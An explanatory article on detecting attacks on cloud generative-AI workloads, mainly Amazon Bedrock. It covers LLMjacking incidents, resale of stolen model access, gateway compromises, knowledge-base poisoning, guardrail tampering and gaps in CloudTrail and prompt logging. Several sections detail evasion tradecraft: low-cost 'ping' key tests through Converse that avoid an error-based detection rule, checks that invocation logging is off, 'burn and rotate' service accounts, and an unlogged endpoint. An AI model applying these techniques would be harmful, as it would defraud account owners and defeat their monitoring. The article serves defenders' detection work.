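# Threat detection for generative AI workloads in the cloud: logs, MITRE ATLAS and attack emulation

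## What is a generative AI workload in the cloud, and how does threat detection work?

A generative AI (GenAI) workload is an application built on a generative model, together with the data, identities, permissions and cloud resources it uses. Many organisations use a managed model service instead of running their own model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, hosts models from several developers. The customer's program sends the service a prompt through an API (a set of requests that one program can make to another) and gets an answer back.

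Threat detection means checking the records these systems produce for signs of abuse. It is meant to catch attacks that prevention misses. An intruder may use stolen credentials to run models on a victim's account, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Intruders may also tamper with the application's documents or switch off its safety filters.

### A customer-service assistant on Bedrock

A customer might ask the assistant on an online retailer's website whether it is too late to return a kettle bought in May. To answer, the assistant needs the shop's returns policy and the customer's order, but a language model on its own has neither. The retailer therefore builds the assistant from several parts.

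The model endpoint is the network address the application sends prompts to. Bedrock has two, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, they leave different traces in the logs. The retailer uses bedrock-runtime.

The returns policy and the product manuals are stored as files in a bucket, a container in Amazon's S3 storage service. A knowledge base makes them searchable. AWS's *Turning data into a knowledge base* describes four steps: Bedrock parses the files, splits each document into chunks, uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that is similar for similar passages), and writes the vectors to an index. When the customer asks about the kettle, Bedrock also turns the question into a vector and retrieves the closest chunks for the model to read. The retailer has to sync the knowledge base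 after any change to the files. Anyone who can write to the bucket can therefore change what the assistant tells customers after the next sync.

An agent looks up the order by running the model in a loop, which AWS describes in *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*. The model interprets the question, writes a rationale for the next step, and picks a function to call or a knowledge base to query. Here the function is a small program that finds an order by its number. Its result is added to the prompt, and the loop repeats until the agent can answer or has to ask the customer for something. *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* explains that AWS has since renamed this product Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. The replacement, AgentCore, keeps the loop but places a gateway between the agent and its functions and knowledge bases.

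A guardrail filters both the customer's message and the model's answer. The retailer lists what to keep out, such as certain topics or personal data. If the message breaks one of these policies, Bedrock returns a preset refusal and discards the model's work, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the message passes, Bedrock checks the answer and can block it or mask the sensitive part.

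Permissions control how these components interact. Every action in a cloud account comes from a principal, which can be a user, a role or a service identity. The website's role can call the agent, the agent's role can run the model and the order lookup, the knowledge base's role can read the bucket, and a few engineers can edit the guardrail. Overly broad permissions give principals access that nobody intended. Incident responders at AWS describe a case from September 2025 in which an intruder took over the role of an ordinary web server and found that it could call Bedrock. The customer confirmed that there was no business reason for that access.

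Microsoft sells comparable parts through Azure OpenAI, and it can now automatically upgrade Azure OpenAI resources to its wider platform, Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft, 2026). Google sells them through Vertex AI, which became Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform this year (THE Journal, *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026).

### What the provider secures and what the customer must watch

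Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* assigns the provider security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer security "in" the cloud. How much the customer has to secure depends on the service.

For Bedrock, AWS secures the data centres, the network and the model service. The customer is responsible for securing the application, including against prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. AWS's *Prompt injection security* compares this to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. A provider can supply a secure database, but the customer still has to write a form that does not pass such commands on. According to AWS's *Incident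 response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service, and customers respond to those on their own side.

One practical reason for the split is that AWS can't tell whether the retailer approved a change. If someone deletes the retailer's guardrail, for example, AWS can record who did it and from which IP address, but not whether they had permission from the retailer.

The customer's share of responsibility can also grow without much notice. In 2026, the security research firm Securosis complained about a new setting on the bedrock-mantle endpoint. One call changes the setting for the whole account, after which the prompts and outputs of certain models go to their developer, Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and has people review anything flagged. Securosis accepts that configuration is the customer's job, but objects that AWS gave no warning, so a principal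 with the right key could change where a company's data goes before the security team knew the setting existed and could write a detection rule for it.

### One event, from API call to analyst

Deleting the assistant's guardrail generates an API call named DeleteGuardrail, whether someone clicks a button in the AWS console or runs a script.

CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records an API call as an event, a structured entry containing the principal, time, source address and call name. By default, it records management events, which change or inspect an account's setup. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes guardrail deletion and ordinary model calls through bedrock-runtime as management events. Agent calls and knowledge base queries are data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns them on and pays for them. CloudTrail's record of a model call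 omits the prompt and answer, which go to a model invocation log only if the customer has enabled it.

Next the event reaches a detection engine, often part of a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from across a company. The engine compares each event with a set of detection rules. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted* (Pedrinazzi, 2026) is a rule for this case. If an event's name is DeleteGuardrail and its source is Bedrock, the engine raises a medium-severity alert. The rule lists deletion by authorised staff as a known cause of false alarms.

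Pedrinazzi wrote the rule in Sigma, an open format for describing log events. SIEM products use different query languages, so a rule written for one doesn't work in another. APNIC's *Sigma* (2021) divides the project into a specification for writing rules, a shared repository of them, and a tool that converts a rule into a given product's query language. The repository held over a thousand rules in 2021 and now holds more than 3,000, according to SigmaHQ, the group that maintains it. They cover every kind of system, not just AI. Vendors also write their own rules. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* detects the same deletion, as well as changes that loosen a guardrail. It runs every five minutes and searches the last six minutes of logs, so consecutive searches overlap by one minute.

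An analyst then checks which principal made the call and whether anyone had approved the change. If it was an engineer with a change ticket, the analyst closes the case. If it was the website's role, which has no reason to touch guardrails, the analyst treats it as an incident and looks for what else that role did. GuardDuty, AWS's own detection service, automates some of this judgement. AWS gives the example of a user who logs in from a new location and then removes guardrails.

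A single event is often not enough to identify an attack, so event correlation combines several. For example, Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* looks for a single access key that lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Developers routinely do both, but an attacker with a stolen key has to do them in that order to find out what the key can access.

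The September 2025 intrusion followed this pattern. As AWS reconstructs it, the intruder tried to create a new user at 15:53 and failed, signed in to the console six minutes later, listed Bedrock's models at 17:20 and called one at 17:25. The role's name appeared in all four events, which let the responders link them. The two Bedrock calls fell well within the time window of Elastic's rule, but the rule would have missed them because it matches only long-term keys and the intruder was using a role's temporary credentials.

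### Measuring a rule's mistakes

A rule produces a false positive when it raises an alert on harmless activity, such as that of the engineer with the ticket. It produces a false negative when it misses an attack, as Elastic's rule would have missed the September intrusion.

The table gives invented figures for a large company that runs Pedrinazzi's rule for a year. In that year, CloudTrail records 100,000 Bedrock events. Engineers delete 46 guardrails in the course of their work, while intruders delete four and disable another by editing it.

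| | Malicious events | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| No alert | 1 | 99,949 | 99,950 |
| Total | 5 | 99,995 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 4 out of 50, or 8%. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of events that the rule classifies correctly, is 99.95%, but it is almost useless for judging the rule because a rule that never fired would score slightly higher.

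Raising recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa. The company could catch the fifth attack by extending the rule to edited guardrails. But if engineers also made 200 harmless edits that year, the analysts would get 251 alerts, five of them for attacks. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 2%.

Recall is also much harder to measure. Analysts can count false positives by working through the alerts, but they have no list of the attacks they missed. The table can show one missed attack only because the example is made up.

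### Torkura's argument for attack emulation

Defenders can get a known number of attacks by carrying them out themselves. Kennedy Torkura proposed this for GenAI workloads in *Enhancing threat detection for GenAI workloads with cloud attack emulation* (Help Net Security, July 2024). The article lists four obstacles to detection.

The most basic obstacle is asset inventory. A security team cannot monitor an assistant if another department built it without telling them, and Torkura found few tools that could discover such workloads and keep a list of them. Logs are of little use without detection rules, and neither open-source projects nor vendors had written many for GenAI services. Torkura also found MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, too generic to describe what an attacker does inside a particular cloud service. The last obstacle is that most cloud attacks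 abuse features that work as intended, so the log entry for an attack, such as a DeleteGuardrail call, can look the same as the entry for routine work.

Torkura used Bedrock as a case study and identified the S3 bucket behind a knowledge base as its weak point. An attacker who alters the files there can poison the assistant's answers. The events that record changes to individual files do not appear in the CloudTrail console without extra configuration, so a team unaware of this would not see the changes.

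The article's remedy is attack emulation, which means carrying out the steps of a real attack under controlled conditions to see what the company's systems log, detect and miss. The retailer could plant an altered file in a test bucket, find that no log recorded it, turn on logging for the missing events and write a detection rule for them.

Torkura is chief technology officer and co-founder of Mitigant, a company that sells this kind of emulation. Three days after the article appeared, Torkura's *Feature Release* (2024) announced that Mitigant's platform could now emulate attacks on AWS's GenAI services. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and any AWS customer can check the bucket example. But the article contains no measurements. It claims that emulation drastically reduces false positives and alert fatigue (when analysts stop taking alerts seriously because so many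 are false), but gives no figures for either before or after emulation.

The shortage of rules has eased since then, but publishing more rules does not remove the other obstacles. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on Bedrock security has five detections, including ones for deleting a knowledge base and turning off model invocation logging. Elastic and Sigma provide further rules.

Emulation also seems unlikely to help with all four. An emulated attack runs against systems the team already knows about, so it will not reveal an assistant missing from the inventory. It can show that a rule fails to fire, which is evidence about recall. The benefit for precision is less direct, because precision depends mostly on how much harmless activity sets the rule off, but a team that has studied the traces of a real attack may be able to write a narrower rule. If the company in the table emulated a guardrail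 deletion every week, Pedrinazzi's rule would catch every one, but the analysts would still have 46 alerts set off by their own engineers.

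## What do attackers do to these workloads?

The best-documented attack on GenAI workloads is LLMjacking, in which an intruder uses models through the victim's cloud account and leaves the victim with the bill. Any account that can call models can be attacked this way, even if its owner hasn't built an AI application. Attackers have also broken into the gateways that companies put between their applications and their models. Tampering with an application's documents, agents or guardrails is known mostly from researchers' tests.

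### The first report of LLMjacking

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the name LLMjacking by analogy with cryptojacking, the hijacking of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. It published its first case in May 2024. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, traced the attack to a system running a version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, with a known security flaw. The attackers got in through the flaw, copied cloud credentials and used them to try Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock.

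They also had a script that tested stolen keys against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure, Vertex AI and model developers' own services, such as those of OpenAI and Mistral. The script did this without asking the models real questions. CloudTrail recorded calls requesting an answer of minus one tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Bedrock always rejects such a request, but the error shows whether the key can use the model. "Access denied" means that it can't, while an error about the invalid number means that it can.

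The attackers then checked whether the account had model invocation logging turned on. Brucato connects this check with OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that the script referred to. The program forwards requests from many users with keys from a shared pool, so a seller can offer access to models without revealing the keys. It rejects any AWS key with logging enabled, so victims have no record of what its users asked.

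Brucato estimated that an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, a worst case calculated from list prices rather than an actual bill. AWS's initial quota for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens a minute, and the input and output prices averaged 1.6 cents per thousand tokens. An attacker using the full quota would therefore add $8 a minute to the victim's bill, or $11,520 a day. Brucato multiplied that by four regions, the separate geographical areas where AWS runs its services, to get $46,080. Few attackers would use the full quota in four regions around the clock, but one who did would also use up the quota that the victim's own application needs.

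### A market in stolen access

The attacks became more frequent. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that the number of IP addresses involved doubled in the first half of 2024, and that model requests rose tenfold in July. Resellers ran proxies like the one in the first case, and SecurityBrief UK describes one that charged $30 a month. Sysdig counted more than two billion tokens across the proxies it could observe. Claude 3 Opus, the most used and most expensive model, accounted for 866 million of those tokens, which cost the keys' owners an estimated $39,000.

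Some of the demand came from people who wanted chatbots without safety filters. The security firm Permiso set up a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts and records attackers, and found intruders using its Bedrock access to run sexual role-play bots, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, describes a role-play campaign in August 2024 that made about 75,000 successful model calls in 48 hours. Some of the output was child sexual exploitation material. For victims of this kind of LLMjacking, the illegal content generated through their own accounts is a more serious problem than the bill.

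At the time, AWS customers had to request access to a model before using it, and the role-play attackers gave an invented business reason in their request. In October 2024, AWS responded by changing the policy it applies to compromised keys so that the policy also blocks Bedrock, but this helps only with leaks that AWS has noticed.

Operation Bizarre Bazaar targeted model endpoints and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that attackers could use without a stolen key. MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Techzine reported that honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, linked it to three cooperating actors. One scanned the internet for open endpoints, and another tested what those endpoints could do. The third ran a website that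 sold discounted access to models from more than 30 providers, advertised it on Discord and Telegram, and accepted PayPal.

The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so they measure how active the scanners were, not how many organisations lost money. They also provide little evidence about managed services such as Bedrock, where every call needs a credential. An open endpoint is more often a model that a company runs on its own server and has forgotten to protect.

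### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) is the most detailed public account of an LLMjacking intrusion. The unnamed victim had left working AWS credentials in public S3 buckets. The buckets held documents for a retrieval system, the same kind of data that the retailer's knowledge base uses. They also had names typical of AI tools, and the attacker was searching for such names.

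The credentials belonged to a user that the victim had probably created to automate Bedrock tasks. This user had limited rights in Bedrock but could read settings across most of the account. The attacker used this access to survey at least ten AWS services, including those that store passwords, databases and encryption keys. In Bedrock, they listed the models, agents and knowledge bases.

The same user could also change the code of programs in Lambda, AWS's service for running small functions such as the retailer's order lookup. A Lambda function acts with the permissions of the role attached to it, not those of the person who edits it, and one of the victim's functions had an administrator's role. The attacker first tried to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin", and failed. They then replaced the function's code three times. The first version targeted a user called adminGH, who was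 not an administrator. The last version created a new access key for a user who was, which gave the attacker administrator rights eight minutes after they stole the credentials.

A detection rule that searches the logs every five minutes, as Elastic's guardrail rule does, would have run once or twice in that time. An analyst would have had almost no time to look at an alert before the attacker had full control.

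The attacker then spread across the account. Brucato and Clark count 19 principals, made up of five users and 14 sessions under six roles, or 11 distinct users and roles. Four of the users already existed, and the attacker took them over by creating new keys for them. The fifth was a new administrator called "backdoor-admin". The attacker also used a tool that changed the source IP address with every request. Responders had linked the events of the September intrusion by a single role name, but neither a single name nor a single address would have been enough to link the events here.

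With administrator rights, the attacker collected passwords, function code, internal files and the victim's own CloudTrail events. In Bedrock, they then checked whether model invocation logging was on, found it off, and called nine models from five developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. For some of the Claude models, they first had to accept terms in AWS's online marketplace, which left more events in the log. Brucato and Clark point out that a call to a model nobody in the account uses is itself a warning sign, and defenders can look for such calls without reading prompts.

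The attacker also prepared to come back. A file they left in the victim's storage described a function that would give fresh Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited its public web address. They lost access before deploying the function.

Finally, the attacker tried to rent a server with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which are used to train and run models. Five attempts to start one of AWS's largest machines failed because AWS had none available. A smaller one, which cost $32.77 an hour (about $23,600 a month), did start, but the attacker shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not tell why, or whether the attacker wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.

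### Signs that the attacker used a language model

Brucato and Clark believe, based on several signs, that the attacker used language models throughout the attack to survey the account, write code and make decisions.

The Lambda code had comments in Serbian and thorough error handling, which the researchers think a person was unlikely to have written in a few minutes. But an attacker could have prepared most of the code in advance, leaving only the name of the victim's administrator to fill in during the attack.

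The attacker also tried to enter AWS accounts unrelated to the victim, including 123456789012 and 210987654321. Brucato and Clark read these numbers as hallucinations, meaning plausible details that a model made up. But AWS uses the first number as a placeholder in its documentation, so a person who carelessly copied an example could make the same mistake. One session was called "claude-session", but callers can choose any session name.

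It seems likely that a language model wrote at least some of the scripts. The best evidence is a setup script for the GPU server, which tried to download training code from an Anthropic GitHub page that does not exist. Language models are known to invent addresses like this, whereas a person has little reason to. The evidence that a model was making decisions during the attack is weaker, since a practised intruder with prepared tools could also have moved this fast.

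### How attackers test stolen keys

The November attacker found the credentials themselves, and many others are publicly exposed. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes a retest of 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public places, such as code histories and published datasets, between August 2022 and August 2026. All had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still did. Of the working keys, 768 gave full control of a company's account. The median one was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it.

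Most leaked keys are useless to an LLMjacker, because their accounts can't call the right models or have no quota left. Attackers therefore use automated tools to find the ones that work. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) planted decoy AWS credentials on honeypots. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of them, using requests disguised as those of AI companies' web crawlers. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried the credentials on the cheapest of Amazon's own models in Bedrock. Similarly, for *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Entro Security leaked working AWS keys on public platforms and watched bots check the keys' permissions and try to call models.

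McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, explains what such a test looks like from the inside. McCloskey works at Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, and examined two scripts that had turned up on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The one described in detail takes a list of AWS keys and puts each of them through the same steps:

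1. It asks AWS which account and principal the key belongs to.
2. It lists the Bedrock models available in each region.
3. It sends a model the single word "ping" and limits the answer to four tokens, so the test costs almost nothing.
4. If any answer comes back, it saves the key as usable.

An optional mode focuses on Claude models. It stops trying Claude in a region if AWS returns the error indicating that Anthropic's use-case form hasn't been submitted for the account. One of the two scripts can also look up the account's promotional credits, which shows how much an attacker could spend before the owner receives a bill.

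The test has changed since 2024. The attackers in Brucato's case sent invalid requests through Bedrock's InvokeModel call and used the resulting errors to test the key. Sysdig published a rule that detects InvokeModel events with a validation error. The newer scripts send a valid request through a different call, Converse. When the key works, the log shows a short, successful conversation with a model, and Sysdig's rule doesn't fire. McCloskey found other tools that still use InvokeModel and advises defenders to watch both calls.

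McCloskey's evidence is the tools, and a script on VirusTotal doesn't show how many accounts its owner got into. For one platform, KMON_NOC, Datadog had only the code behind its web pages. That code handles Bedrock access as a separate item to check, copy and export, which suggests that the platform's users value it separately from the rest of an AWS account.

### Resale and losses in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2026. In some of them, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, more than twice Brucato's worst-case estimate from 2024. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before the access ended, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These cases were serious enough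 for the victims to call in Mandiant, so they show how bad an attack can get rather than what a typical one costs.

Attackers most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. A group that Google calls UNC6993 entered through a misconfigured key for a service account, an identity that programs use. It also used a fake application page to trick people into pasting in data from their logged-in session with a model service. The data contained an active access token, which let the group in without a password or second login step.

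*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which attackers switched on model services that their victims had never used. A company that has decided against generative AI can therefore still be a victim, and it is less likely than most to watch for model calls.

Google also found that attackers now specialize, with some groups breaking in and others running what it calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool and resell stolen access, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. One such service sells unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan, according to Tredger (2026) in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*. Google believes the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The researchers linked the service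 to an actor who made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

If the whole bill came from those calls, each one cost almost $2, which would mean very long prompts or answers. Alternatively, the charges may have built up over a longer period. Either way, the seller earned far less than the victim lost. At $60 a month, the seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in $1 million.

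One attacker adapted to the victim's controls using a method the report calls "burn and rotate". They created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the provider's billing page to see how much they had cost the victim. A rule that counts model calls per principal would produce many modest totals, but the cloud account's overall bill would still show the full amount.

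Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on. The forecast is plausible because an LLMjacker can run up a six-figure bill in a day, while cryptojacking uses up a victim's resources gradually.

### Hijacked gateways

Many companies route their applications' model requests through a gateway, a program that forwards each request to Bedrock, OpenAI or another provider and tracks spending. The gateway must hold credentials for all of those providers, so an attacker who breaks into it can get them all at once.

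In July, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that intruders were using AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock to mine cryptocurrency. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of attacks on LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway. Those attackers also mined cryptocurrency, and they collected credentials and set up ways to return. Mining needs a processor rather than a language model, so a security team that watched only for unusual Bedrock calls would miss it.

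eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots recorded similar attacks: credential theft, cryptomining and attempted prompt injection.

In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% either accepted a default master key or required no key. Wiz also found a flaw that let an outsider open a session with a made-up token, and another that let a logged-in user run any program on the gateway's server. It found both flaws by searching LiteLLM's code with an AI coding tool, so the findings don't show that attackers have exploited them.

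In October an attacker released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the project had accidentally published a file containing a master key in May, then removed the file without revoking the key. The attacker later used the key to get control of the project's code. The malicious release stayed on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for about two hours, and Wiz counted some 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often fetch the same package many times. About four and a half hours after uploading the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which models they gave access to.

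### XM Cyber's eight paths into Bedrock

LLMjackers want the model and have little interest in what the victim built with it. The security firm XM Cyber looked at what an attacker could do to the application. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the firm's researchers had found eight ways to attack a Bedrock environment and confirmed through testing that they work. These include manipulating logs, compromising knowledge bases, hijacking agents and tampering with guardrails. Another involves flows, fixed sequences of steps that link models to functions and data.

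These paths use permissions that the attacker already has, so they can follow a credential theft. An intruder in the retailer's account could poison the knowledge base through its bucket, as Torkura warned, but could also give the agent new instructions or stop the guardrail from masking personal data. The damage a stolen key can do depends on which of these permissions its owner had and what the assistant is connected to. XM Cyber's examples of connected data include customer records in Salesforce and documents in SharePoint.

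XM Cyber's evidence comes from its own tests, and little in the incidents above can be compared with it. The attackers in Sysdig's two cases checked the logging settings but did not change them. The attacker in November 2025 searched for agents and knowledge bases, which suggests an interest in them, but the victim's account had neither.

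## Which logs record an attack, and which actions go unrecorded?

An AWS account with default settings records most of what a typical LLMjacker does, but much less of what an intruder does to an assistant's documents and none of the prompts sent to the model. *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Torkura, 2026) describes Bedrock's logs as fragmented, because prompts, function runs, document access and changes to settings each go to a different place. The table lists these places for an assistant like the retailer's.

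| Log | What it records | On by default? | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail management events | Changes to the account's setup, and most model calls through bedrock-runtime | Yes, for 90 days | Prompts, answers, agent calls, changes to single files |
| CloudTrail data events for Bedrock | Agent calls, knowledge base queries, guardrail checks, and model calls through bedrock-mantle | No | The text of prompts and answers |
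| Model invocation log | Prompts and answers, with the caller, model and token counts | No | The caller's IP address; any call through bedrock-mantle |
| Function logs | Errors, and whatever the function's code writes out | Yes, if the function's role has permission to write logs | Who changed the code; anything the code does not report |
| CloudTrail data events for S3 | Who read, wrote or deleted a file | No | What changed inside the file |
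| Vector-store logs | Searches of the index and changes to it | No | Whether the new content is true |

### What CloudTrail records by default

CloudTrail's free event history holds the last 90 days of management events, and nobody can edit it. It would show an intruder deleting the retailer's guardrail, giving the agent new instructions or replacing the order lookup's code. It would also show the main model calls (InvokeModel, Converse and their streaming versions).

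According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, each search of the event history covers only one account and one region, and accepts only one filter besides the time range. An analyst can filter by user or by type of call, but not both. The attackers in Brucato's first LLMjacking case tried models in the seven regions that offered Bedrock at the time, so finding all the calls could have taken seven searches.

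Ninety days is also short, given that leaked keys often work for years. To keep events longer, a company creates a trail, which copies them to an S3 bucket and can cover every region. AWS doesn't charge for delivering the first copy of management events, only for storing it. Event history is separate from any trail, so an intruder who switches off the trail does not erase the last 90 days of events.

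Model calls are easy to overlook even when CloudTrail has recorded them. Each event has a field showing whether the call was read-only, and AWS counts sending a prompt as read-only because it changes nothing in the account. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* warns that a filter for changes will hide these calls, so an analyst who relies on one could miss an intruder who has run up a six-figure bill.

A company can make this mistake permanent by keeping only "write" events in its long-term record. AWS's *Logging management events* suggests this setting to exclude the huge number of routine encryption calls, but the setting would presumably exclude most model calls too.

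The read-only label isn't consistent, either. The real InvokeModel and Converse events that Sysdig published in 2024 have it, but AWS's sample InvokeModel event from October 2023 does not. Searching for model calls by name is safer than relying on the label.

A streaming call, in which the answer arrives piece by piece, produces a second event when the answer is complete. Both events have the same name, caller and address, and only the event type distinguishes them, so an analyst who counts both will count each streaming call twice. The second event also records the number of tokens, so a defender can see how heavily someone is using a model without storing any of the text. In AWS's example, the prompt had 18,694 tokens and the answer 356.

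Some steps in an attack on Bedrock appear in the logs under another service's name. For example, if an intruder requests a higher limit on model calls, the event appears under Service Quotas, so a search for Bedrock events will not find it.

CloudTrail can also record events incorrectly. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) describes a fault that began in July 2024, when CloudTrail started logging failed model calls as successful. Sysdig's rule for detecting tests of stolen keys relied on logged errors, so it had nothing to match. Sysdig reported the fault on 17 July, and AWS told Sysdig on 9 August that the fault had been fixed.

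### Calls that leave no trace by default

By default, CloudTrail does not record data events such as agent calls, knowledge base queries, flows, and a few less common ways of calling a model, including two-way streams and background jobs.

The biggest gap is the bedrock-mantle endpoint. An ordinary model call there is a data event called CreateInference. AWS notes that these events have a different source name, so a search or rule written for the older endpoint will miss them even after the customer has turned on logging for them. Model invocation logging does not cover bedrock-mantle.

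The retailer's assistant uses bedrock-runtime, but an intruder whose stolen key works on both endpoints can use bedrock-mantle instead, which leaves no record of model calls by default. The attack tools that Sysdig and Datadog have described used InvokeModel and Converse, which CloudTrail does record, so attackers could exploit this gap but are not known to have done so. The retailer can close it by turning on data events for bedrock-mantle, or by denying its principals access to that endpoint, since none of its applications need it.

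Guardrail checks are also data events, and more informative than most. The event shows whether the guardrail intervened and what kind of content it detected, such as violence or an email address, but doesn't include the message text. If several guardrails checked the same message, the event doesn't show which one detected what.

A guardrail's own events show the attempts it blocks, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection. But a successful bypass can leave the same kind of event as a harmless question, one in which the guardrail found nothing. Torkura's claim that model invocation logs are the only way to detect jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrail bypasses is therefore too strong for blocked attempts, but closer to the truth for those that get through.

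Even with data events turned on, CloudTrail may record that an agent called a tool but not what the agent sent or received. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* states that CloudTrail redacts the contents of requests and responses at the gateway between an AgentCore agent and its functions.

### How a poisoned document can go unnoticed

Suppose an intruder replaces the retailer's returns policy with a version that tells customers to email their card details to a fraudulent address. The attack has three stages, and by default CloudTrail records only the second:

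1. The intruder uploads the new file to the S3 bucket. This is a data event.
2. Someone syncs the knowledge base, which loads the file into the index. This is a management event.
3. A customer asks about returns, and the assistant retrieves the false policy. This is a data event.

The sync looks like any other, and the retailer may well have started it. If an engineer runs it after updating a product manual, the only logged event is the engineer's routine sync.

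AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to turn on data events for buckets that hold sensitive or business-critical data. These events would show which principal uploaded the file and when, but not the file's earlier contents, so the retailer would also need an earlier copy for comparison. In his 2024 article for Help Net Security, Torkura named Security Lake and CloudTrail Lake, two AWS services for storing and searching logs, as ways to capture the missing events. An ordinary trail can also capture them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

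An intruder can also leave the files alone and write false entries straight into the vector index. The bucket's log won't show this, and the log that would depends on where the retailer keeps its index:

- **S3 Vectors.** Adding, deleting and searching for vectors are all data events, as AWS's *Logging with Amazon CloudTrail for S3 Vectors* explains, so they are off by default.
- **OpenSearch Serverless.** Searches and changes to the index are also data events. CloudTrail could not record them until November 2025, when AWS announced the feature in AWS's *Amazon OpenSearch Serverless now adds audit logs for data plane APIs* (2025).
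- **Managed OpenSearch.** CloudTrail records changes to the configuration but never searches or bulk writes. For those, AWS directs customers to OpenSearch's separate audit logs.

A team that moves its index from one product to another may therefore have to set up its logging again.

### Function logs

The retailer's order lookup runs on Lambda, which sends each function's log to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, if the function's role has permission to write there. The log contains errors and anything the developer chose to record. If the code logs every order number, a responder can see which orders the agent looked up during an attack, but if it logs nothing, the log shows little more than that the function ran.

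An intruder who replaces a function's code also controls what it writes from then on, so defenders have to look for the replacement, which CloudTrail records as a management event. Each run of the function is a data event.

### What the prompt log adds

The model invocation log is the only one of these logs that contains whole conversations. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, customers have to turn it on separately in each account and region, and choose whether to keep text, images, video or embeddings. A company that has turned on logging can therefore still have no record of a conversation if the call went through a region where logging was off or contained a type of content that nobody had selected.

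Long prompts are another gap. An entry holds up to 100 KB of input and 100 KB of output, or roughly 100,000 characters each. Anything longer goes to S3 as a separate file, but customers who send the log to CloudWatch have to set up an S3 location for it. The entry also lacks the caller's IP address, so an analyst tracing the source of a suspicious prompt has to find the matching event in CloudTrail.

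Sysdig's 2024 research shows what prompt text can add to CloudTrail records. Sysdig had prompt logging on while attackers used Bedrock with stolen credentials, and it recorded more than 85,000 requests, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. CloudTrail alone could have shown that surge, but the prompts showed that about 95% of the content was role-play. One user, however, was a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a diploma project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. The student's calls would have looked much the same as the role-players' calls in CloudTrail.

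The lack of a prompt log matters most to a victim whose account has produced illegal material, as in the role-play campaign that Wiz described, because the company can't find out what the intruder generated. Turning logging on after discovering the break-in captures only later activity. Companies that have never used Bedrock are especially likely to lack this log, since they have had no reason to turn logging on and, as AWS points out, intruders don't usually turn it on either.

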